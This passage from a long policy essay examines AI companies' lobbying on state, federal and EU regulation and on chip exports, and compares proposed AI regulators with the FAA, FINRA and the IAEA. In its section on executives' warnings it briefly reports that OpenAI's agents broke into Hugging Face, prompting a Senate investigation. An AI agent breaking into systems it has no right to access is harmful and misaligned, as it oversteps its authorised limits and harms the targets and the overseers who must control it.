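Most of that money can't explain the weaker law, because Hochul had made her deal months before the primary. The November announcement came early enough to matter, but it threatened Bores, who wanted a strict law, not Hochul, who weakened it. If the campaign changed policy, it probably did so by frightening legislators elsewhere. Researchers could test this by checking whether legislators with ambitions for Congress sponsored fewer AI safety bills after November 2025 than colleagues without such ambitions.

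### Federal preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March, and large technology companies and investors lobbied for the moratorium. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

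This was industry's most visible defeat, but the contest was less one-sided than the vote count suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and its defeat was clear. The opposition included Republican governors, state attorneys general of both parties, child safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. Many of them had no particular interest in frontier AI and objected because the moratorium threatened so many state laws at once.

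Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them.

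An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey the laws in California and New York. But the order fits a pattern that Carpenter and Moss describe. They write that officials in George W. Bush's administration favoured preemption as a way to deregulate, and that two federal banking agencies had used it to shield national banks and thrifts from state mortgage laws. Executive action deserves more suspicion when Congress has just refused to do the same thing. Trump's defenders can answer that voters elected him too, and that he campaigned on removing restrictions on AI.

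By autumn 2026 preemption was still only a proposal in Congress, but the proposals had changed. The 2025 moratorium included no federal safety rules, while the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 and Anthropic's draft bill both pair preemption with federal requirements. Companies that want preemption now have to offer something in exchange, a sign that their first attempt failed. Whether they succeed this time depends more on how strict the federal requirements are than on whether preemption passes.

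### Nvidia and chip exports

Nvidia's case differs from the others because the president can loosen most export controls without asking Congress. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's chip export rule, which Nvidia had criticised, just before companies had to start complying.

A month earlier, in April, Nvidia had failed to stop the administration from requiring a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier limits, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion because of the new requirement. Jensen Huang met Trump in July. Within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce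 Department changed its rules accordingly in January 2026.

The timing points to Huang's influence. The administration restricted a weak chip in April but was allowing a much stronger one by December, and Huang had met the person who made the decision. The government justified the change by saying that Chinese companies should depend on American technology, an argument Huang had been making in public for months.

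Trump may have had other reasons to approve the chip sales. The United States was negotiating with China over trade and rare earth minerals, which American manufacturers needed, and it could offer chips in return. The revenue share gave Trump a reason to approve sales regardless of what Huang told him. Some of his advisers, including David Sacks, already believed that export controls would push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Huang may have given an argument to people who were looking for one, much as lobbyists in Hall and Deardorff's theory help legislators who already agree with them.

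Whether the policy served the public interest is also disputed. It could serve both American security and Nvidia if selling chips slows China's own chip industry, but it benefited Nvidia and harmed the public interest if the chips mainly help Chinese developers train more powerful models. To judge between these, an official could check whether Chinese chipmakers' sales and investment fell when Nvidia's chips became available. The comparison is complicated because China's government discouraged its companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed the sales.

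Congress gave Nvidia another win that December by leaving the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. The proposal would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of these chips, had supported it. Because Nvidia prevailed over two other very large companies, it's hard to describe the outcome as industry capture.

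### Wins, defeats and where influence looks strongest

| Case | What companies gained | What they lost | What a claim of capture still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models stayed out of the high-risk class; high-risk rules start later | Binding rules for powerful models, new bans and a stronger AI Office | Proof that lobbying, not missing standards or a better argument, caused the changes |
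| California | A veto, then a law with lighter duties | A state law that several of them didn't want | Proof that Newsom would otherwise have signed SB 1047 |
| New York | No ban on releasing dangerous models; much lower penalties | A state law with a 72-hour reporting deadline | Evidence of why Hochul insisted on the amendments |
| Preemption | An executive order against state laws | The Senate vote and the defence bill; state laws remain in force | A federal law to examine |
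| Chip exports | Permission to sell stronger chips to China | Billions of dollars on the H20; a share of revenue | Agreement on whether the sales harm the public |

None of the five cases meets Carpenter and Moss's full standard. Chip exports and the New York amendments come closest, where policy moved furthest toward what companies wanted and one person made the crucial decision. Huang's influence on Trump is easier to believe than OpenAI's on the AI Act, because the European law had to pass through three institutions that often disagreed.

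How much companies ask for also seems to affect whether they succeed. They have rarely prevented regulation outright, and their most ambitious attempt lost by 98 votes. They have had more success removing the parts of a bill that would constrain them most, such as audits, bans on release and large penalties. A broad moratorium alarms governors, parents and musicians, but very few people outside the industry will call their representative about an auditing clause.

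Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this kind of weakening. The laws that have passed mostly exempt small developers, so there is little sign yet of the entry barriers Stigler would have predicted. The requirements that were dropped would mainly have applied to the largest developers.

Famous fights are an unrepresentative sample, however, because a bill usually becomes famous when someone resists the companies. The table probably leaves out the companies' easiest wins. If a legislator never introduces a bill for fear of a super PAC, or an agency drops an idea after a private meeting, there is no first draft to compare with the final text.

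## What do the regulators that executives propose as models show?

No AI regulator has existed long enough to show how it would treat frontier developers after twenty years of working with them. The three chief executives chose much older bodies as models: the FAA for aircraft (Amodei), FINRA for stockbrokers (Hassabis) and the IAEA for nuclear sites (Altman). By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring their own body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

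| | FAA | FINRA | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, mostly through taxes on air travel | The brokerage firms it oversees | Member states |
| Who sets the standards | The FAA | FINRA, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Member states, through treaties and the agency's board |
| Who inspects | FAA staff, and manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA | FINRA's examiners | The agency's inspectors, within limits each state has agreed to |
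| Who can stop a product | The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet | FINRA can suspend firms and bar brokers, but doesn't test investments before brokers sell them | The agency can't; it reports violations to the UN Security Council |

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

A manufacturer can't sell a new aircraft in the United States until the FAA certifies the design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has let people in the industry do some of the checking, as other countries' regulators do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how far this went:

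1. Under the old system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers. Each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. A former Boeing engineer recalled knowing that they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would.
2. In 2005 the FAA began to authorise whole companies instead. Boeing now chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts.
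3. In 2013 the FAA gave Boeing 28 of the 87 tasks involved in certifying the 737 MAX. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91.
4. In March 2017 the FAA certified the aircraft.

An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA. Only 24 people in the office were engineers, and six of those were senior.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed.

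Boeing also learned that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a result the pilot found catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it, because no rule required them to. In 2016 another of these employees asked whether repeated activation would be too much for pilots. Boeing made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA about the concern.

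In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

### Capture, or a bad procedure?

The committee's staff blamed Boeing's technical mistakes and secrecy, and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical. Boeing had certified the MAX as an update to a 1967 design, and the experts the panel interviewed said that treating it as a new aircraft would not have brought stricter scrutiny. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the update procedure had let Boeing avoid many newer safety rules.

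The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software, until after the first crash. If officials had broken good rules, a government could copy the rules and hire better officials. For anyone designing an AI regulator, this finding is more worrying than corruption because it suggests that the process itself was inadequate.

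Delegation alone is weak evidence of capture, since an agency short of engineers might delegate just as much without favouring anyone. The committee's better evidence is that FAA managers twice sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, over rudder cables on the MAX and over lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of the certification staff who responded thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But in Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA also perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

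Flying in the United States nonetheless became very safe under this system. American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger died in those nine years. The FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in twenty years. These figures leave out the 346 people who died on the MAX, because they were flying with Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. An official who judged the FAA by its domestic record would have missed its worst failure. Still, a regulator that had simply served manufacturers would be unlikely to have such a good domestic record.

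Part of the credit belongs to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't certify aircraft. It has no approvals to defend, so it can criticise the FAA freely. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, it faulted both Boeing's safety assessment and the FAA's review of it. Foreign regulators provided another check. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, although they had earlier let it fly.

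#### What the FAA changed

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. After a panel flew off a MAX in midair in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX jets a month.

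The production limit was a serious penalty because Boeing earns nothing from aircraft it can't build. Fines had been much weaker. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the years when most of the violations took place, so the settlement came to about 15 cents for every $1,000 of that profit.

From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing did the final inspections in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing do the final inspections of all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The monthly limit had by then risen to 47. An AI regulator could copy this by testing some models itself and comparing its results with the developers' own. But Boeing's inspectors may have been more careful because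 they knew the FAA was comparing results, so the regulator would have to keep making occasional checks.

The FAA has kept some control. In November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to life* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026). It is less certain that the FAA's inspectors would notice a problem. A later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in how they oversaw 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth).

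### A regulator that its members pay for

FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, all of which must belong to it. The SEC can delete or rewrite those rules. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

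That majority is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests change and pull the board away from the public's priorities. They also compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. The comparison fits best where a developer can choose its own tester, as it could under Anthropic's draft bill. It fits FINRA less well, because brokers can't take their fees to a more lenient alternative.

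Research on FINRA's results is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people from the business, so it could have kept more repeat offenders out.

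FINRA also lets brokers ask arbitrators to delete customers' complaints from its public database. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob's *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) found that brokers who had complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had deleted only baseless complaints, those brokers should have behaved about as well as everyone else. In 2023 FINRA made deletion harder, for example by requiring all three arbitrators on a panel to agree.

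Neither study compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, and a government agency might have done no better. FINRA missed chances to catch Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, but so did the SEC. The SEC also failed to act effectively on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor. Researchers could measure brokers' misconduct only because FINRA publishes so many of their records, and no comparable database exists for AI developers.

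Hassabis's plan includes testing products for danger before they go on sale, which FINRA doesn't do. FINRA's power to shut a firm down is also less secure since a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that tried to block a model could expect the same challenge, so a government agency would probably have to back the decision.

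### The IAEA's two jobs

The IAEA began work in 1957 under a statute that requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to make sure, as far as it can, that its help doesn't serve military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections and promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Altman's forum would offer a similar bargain over advanced AI.

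An agency that promotes nuclear power has a reason to play down its dangers. The United States ended this conflict at home in 1975, when it replaced its Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to a separate body that didn't promote the industry. Congress also removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties in 1996. But the IAEA's promotion and inspection work is harder to separate, because some governments might not let inspectors in unless the agency also promised them nuclear technology.

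The agency's inspections depend heavily on what governments allow. Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked material a country had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while they visited its declared sites. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

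The International Atomic Energy Agency depends on governments for money, but this hasn't always made it compliant. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. He was right on both points, but the invasion went ahead later that month.

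The IAEA is therefore better evidence about inspecting governments than about resisting companies. Altman's forum would also certify companies, but the IAEA offers little guidance on that because national regulators license nuclear plants.

### Cigarettes and the ozone layer

Even a well-designed regulator has to decide when to believe the industry. The relation between what companies said and what was true was very different for cigarettes than for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

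In January 1954 American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to put people's health before every other business consideration. A year earlier Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research for his company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the chief executives of that company and six other tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't consider nicotine addictive.

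Prosecutors never charged the seven men with perjury. Most had testified only about what they believed, and it is very hard to prove that someone doesn't hold a stated belief. The companies' documents were much more useful to the public than the men's testimony. A leak exposed Brown & Williamson's files in 1994, and lawsuits forced the industry to release millions more pages. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

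Unlike tobacco executives, AI executives warn about their own products. The tobacco case is more relevant to their reassurances, such as a claim that a model is safe enough to release. It suggests that an official should want to see what the company's own scientists had written before the executive spoke.

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont argued for years that the evidence was too weak to justify strict limits, and it cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it began supporting an international limit.

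The limit had commercial advantages for DuPont. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. An international agreement would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, which an American law alone would not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that these advantages help explain the company's position.

But the evidence mattered too. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Six months later, on 4 March 1988, DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.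 Its competitors and possible substitutes had hardly changed in those three weeks, although the panel's report made stricter rules more likely.

Governments later tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out, and according to a UN-backed scientific assessment from 2022, the ozone layer over most of the world should recover by about 2040. An official would have made a serious mistake by rejecting the limits because DuPont might profit, or by waiting for DuPont to support them, which took twelve years. In both cases, scientists outside the companies had published the warning long before the industry accepted it.

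### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aviation resembles frontier AI in having very few large firms. Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger jets, so the FAA can't punish it severely without hurting airlines and their passengers. FINRA could expel almost any of its members without most investors noticing. An AI version with five members would depend much more on each of them, and if they paid equal shares, it would lose a fifth of its income whenever one refused to pay. Thomas sees an advantage in rivalry, because each member will want the body to investigate the others. Rivalry might not help with a rule that all five dislike.

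AI also changes much faster than aircraft. The FAA spent about four years on the MAX after first dividing up the work in 2013, and still missed the danger of MCAS. The body Hassabis proposes would have up to 30 days to test a model. Software can be tested faster because testers can run thousands of trials at once, but a month leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

Existing regulators know much better what to measure. The FAA can count deaths per passenger. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody has a comparable unit for an AI model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI systems soon get nearly full marks on tests, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate can go out of date when the system changes. They recommend certifying a developer's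 procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. That would help regulators keep up with fast-changing systems, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a company can follow an approved procedure and still produce a dangerous machine.

Aviation and frontier AI also differ in who controls access to information. A manufacturer that refuses to show the FAA its data gets no certificate. Frontier developers, according to Nguyen and colleagues, decide for themselves whether to give testers access to each release, and they do so under confidentiality agreements. A body that copied FINRA's board but not its compulsory membership would see only what developers chose to show it.

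Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes, which are public and usually leave evidence of their cause. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026) that people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". Less tolerance would give AI developers a stronger reason to investigate their failures, but it would help little against a danger that might kill thousands of people the first time it appeared.

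Aviation regulators have not solved the problem of how to review changes to an already certified product, and this problem would be worse in AI. Boeing presented the MAX as an update, and the FAA concentrated on the parts that had changed, which made it easier to miss how MCAS affected the rest of the aircraft and its pilots. The Department of Transportation OIG recommended that the FAA revise its rule on changed products, and still lists that recommendation as open. AI developers update their models constantly, so a regulator would have to decide how much change makes a model new.

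## Should executives' statements count in policy at all?

Boeing's staff knew things about MCAS that the FAA needed to know, and they had reasons not to share them. Governments are in a similar position with AI developers. Some people conclude that companies should be stopped from writing AI rules, while others expect rules written without the companies to fail. People also disagree about the executives' warnings. Some want governments to act on them quickly, while President Trump has called them a hoax.

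### Who should write the rules?

Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, which tracks ties between American officials and business. He told Chalfant that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". His reason is that American companies exist to enrich their shareholders, so nobody should believe one that claims to serve the public. He still thinks the government should collect as much information from companies as possible.

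Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made a similar case in a 2023 *Financial Times* column, *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*. She imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering. She thinks Congress would laugh at him, yet senators had asked Altman to suggest people who could run an AI regulator. When Eric Schmidt argued that only companies had the expertise to set limits on AI, Schaake answered that lawmakers aren't experts in farming or medicine either, but they regulate both.

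Schaake's comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, but it doesn't show that Congress could do without the industry's knowledge until they are hired. Legislators can regulate medicines without being doctors because the Food and Drug Administration employs scientists who can assess a drug trial. The American office that tests AI models is still building up its staff.

Her evidence about Altman's conduct is more useful. Days after telling the Senate in May 2023 that he welcomed regulation, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned rules. When European regulators reacted badly, he promised to open an office there. He could consistently welcome one law and reject another, but people who heard only his testimony would have learned little about which laws he would accept.

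Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, thinks the bigger problem is what governments don't know. He told Chalfant that companies have distinct knowledge of the abilities that emerge in new models and of how well safety tests work, and that rules that ignore this knowledge could fail or do harm. But he also says that campaign money and the revolving door have undermined public trust in cooperation between government and industry.

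Nathan Leamer goes further, calling it a "dangerous fantasy" to think governments can regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length, and predicting "ignorant policy" as the result. He runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, the super PAC network that campaigns against strict AI rules.

Neither Hauser nor Schaake wants officials to write AI rules without consulting developers, which is the position Leamer's objection would defeat. Schaake writes that governments should listen to executives but never take their words at face value. All four agree that officials need what the companies know, but they disagree about who should turn that knowledge into rules.

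Suppose Congress wants a law to cover only models above some threshold of computing power. A developer can give officials information, such as how many models each possible threshold would cover, without writing the rule by picking the threshold itself. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the developer can also influence the choice by deciding which thresholds to describe.

### Acting on the warnings or dismissing them

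Max Stier, who heads the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that political leaders didn't seem to understand the crisis and that "delay is going to prove very costly." The Center for Humane Technology's *Can We Govern AI?* (2023) similarly argued that if governments wait for more harm before they regulate, it may be too late. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment."

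If officials wait for proof from someone with no stake, millions of people may already be using a model by the time they get it. Independent scientists could study cigarettes and CFCs without the manufacturers' permission, but outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

Some evidence doesn't depend on an executive's word, though. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and he didn't have to trust Altman to see that the break-in warranted it. Lawmakers who believe an executive's warning also still have to decide what to do about it. Days after the executives called for more oversight, Senator John Kennedy was planning a bill to require that developers be able to shut their systems down. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on separate legislation, which Thune said should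 deal with the more advanced threats without stifling innovation.

Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September he called AI's risks a "hoax" and said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". ABC7 Chicago's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026) reported that he also insisted he wasn't downplaying the risk, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a hoax.

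Even if people were issuing warnings as part of a conspiracy to limit AI, the warnings could still be true. Trump's election gives him a much better claim than Amodei to decide what the country should do about AI, but no better knowledge of what AI agents can do. And if Trump himself is the safeguard, it lasts only until his term ends in January 2029.

Two weeks later, Trump announced an agreement for the industry to police itself, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The companies accepted voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. Trump had dismissed the executives' account of the danger but was now relying on them to control it, which is nearly the reverse of what Hauser recommends. A defender could call the agreement a precaution that imposes little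 burden, against a danger that Trump considers unlikely. But it works only if the companies keep their promises, and many companies have kept such promises poorly.

Some sceptics dismiss the warnings as hype without alleging a conspiracy. Their argument is better than the conspiracy claim, but the forecasting record is only a reason to discount the dates executives give, not to expect slow progress.

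### Unreliable or unelected?

Critics of the executives often treat two objections as one: that executives are unreliable witnesses, and that unelected people shouldn't set public policy even when they are right. Hauser's reason is that companies are out to make money. That is a reason not to believe them, but his conclusion is about who should write the law. If executives were honest and always right, his reason would no longer apply, but most people still wouldn't want them to write the laws that govern their own companies.

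In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone is entitled to rule others because they know better. For example, a patient can accept a doctor's diagnosis and still refuse the operation.

The two objections affect different kinds of statement.

| Statement | Objection that executives are unreliable | Objection that nobody elected them |
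|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Applies fully | Hardly applies, because a forecast is right or wrong whoever makes it |
| Warning | Applies to how likely and how severe the harm is | Applies to any judgement about how much risk is acceptable |
| Report | Applies until someone checks the facts | Doesn't apply, and an elected government can demand the report |
| Proposal | Applies to claims about what the rule would do and cost | Applies fully, because a rule decides who bears the risks and costs |

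Confusing the objections leads to mistakes in both directions. Suppose a company reports that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. An official might ignore the report because nobody elected the company, but that objection is about the company's power and has no bearing on whether the report is true. Another official might support Amodei's bill because his forecasts have been fairly good, even though forecasting well doesn't entitle him to decide what the law should be.

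Executives can reasonably propose AI policy even though nobody elected them. Farmers, doctors and trade unions also ask legislators for laws, and a legislator who understands a company's proposal and votes for it has made the decision. The objection that nobody elected the executives is much stronger when legislators adopt text that they couldn't explain or amend without the company's help, or give a company a hearing that its critics can't get.

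Anyone who objects to executives writing AI law should also object to leaving decisions about releasing dangerous models entirely to them. If no law governs those releases, a few unelected executives decide how much risk everyone else must bear. Carmakers also make decisions that affect strangers' safety, but they must meet safety standards, and regulators can order a recall.

### When is a speaker's interest a fair reason for doubt?

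People who defend the executives sometimes reply that dismissing a claim because of who made it is a fallacy, which is true of arguments but mostly not of testimony. Logicians call this the genetic fallacy, or an ad hominem argument when it targets the speaker personally.

Samuel Johnson liked an old comparison of testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer, and of argument to a bolt from a crossbow, which hits just as hard whoever shoots it. Amodei's claim that competition discourages companies from slowing down is an argument, because readers can examine the reasoning for themselves. His statement that Anthropic has given up revenue for the sake of its mission is testimony until the company provides figures. His stake in Anthropic is a fair reason to doubt that statement, but only a reason to read the argument carefully and look for what it leaves out.

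The same standard applies to Leamer. His argument fails against Hauser and Schaake because it attacks a position they don't hold, not because he has ties to a super PAC. But his statement that emerging industries have a "long and successful history" of helping to shape policy is a factual claim from an interested speaker, so an official should ask for examples and look for failures he didn't mention.

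The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, how people qualified to assess experts rate them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A speaker's interests are therefore legitimate evidence, but only one kind among several. He cites a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. But a reader should still expect company-sponsored studies to reach unfavourable conclusions less often.

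Goldman notes that if only one of two disagreeing speakers has a reason to lie, that speaker loses much credibility. This seldom helps with AI, because Amodei and Jensen Huang both have a lot at stake. Counting supporters doesn't help either if they don't judge for themselves. Goldman points out that followers who would believe a guru whether or not he was right add nothing to his credibility, however many there are.

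Credentials are evidence of expertise only within their field. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures. The prize is strong evidence of his scientific ability and his understanding of AI, but very weak evidence that he knows how to design a regulator.

Officials can also learn from how executives handle objections. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow a technical argument may still notice which expert has an answer to the other's points, but he warns that a quick, smooth reply may reflect debating skill rather than knowledge. Chief executives are practiced public speakers with staff to prepare them, so officials should give little credit for polish and more for a direct answer to the hardest objection.

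### The cost of each mistake

An official who has decided how far to trust a warning still has to decide how sure to be before acting on it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be much surer that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

In this invented example, a danger from a new model would do $100 billion of harm if it is real. The official has three options:

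- Do nothing.
- Require a safety test, which would cost the public $2 billion in delayed products and prevent half of the harm.
- Ban the model's release for a year, which would cost $12 billion and prevent 90% of the harm.

The public bears the cost of the test or the ban whether or not the danger is real. The table adds that cost to the harm the official should still expect.

| Official's belief that the danger is real | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost with the test | Expected cost with the ban | Best choice |
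|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | $3 billion | $12.2 billion | Do nothing |
| 20% | $20 billion | $12 billion | $14 billion | Test |
| 27% | $27 billion | $15.5 billion | $14.7 billion | Ban |

Acting on a false warning would waste $2 billion or $12 billion, while ignoring a true one would cost $100 billion. The test is therefore worth requiring if the official thinks the warning has more than a 4% chance of being true. An official who already puts the chance at 20% should require the test without hearing from any executive, so arguing about Amodei's motives would not change that decision.

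The executive's credibility matters much more for the ban than for the test, since the ban is the better choice only if the official's belief is above 25%. Even a weak warning, like that of the executive in the earlier example who warns too readily, could justify the ban by raising that belief from 20% to 27%. If the ban also helped Chinese developers take the lead, and so cost $20 billion, the official would need to be at least 45% sure.

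An insincere executive could exploit this reasoning to get almost any cheap measure adopted by describing a large enough disaster, without persuading anyone that it was likely. If the harm were $10 trillion, for example, the test would be worthwhile even if the official thought the harm only 0.04% likely. The official should therefore get independent estimates of both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

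False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay did the public very little harm, but it gave sceptics an example to cite whenever a developer called a model dangerous. A false alarm that led to a year-long ban would damage the credibility of the next warning much more.

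Policy also depends on value judgments, such as how much a life or a lead over China is worth. Executives may have the best available estimate of how likely a danger is, but they have no special authority on those judgments. When an executive calls a model "safe enough", they are making a factual claim about the model and also deciding how much risk other people should accept. Officials can use the executive's evidence for the factual claim, but they should decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

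### What Americans think

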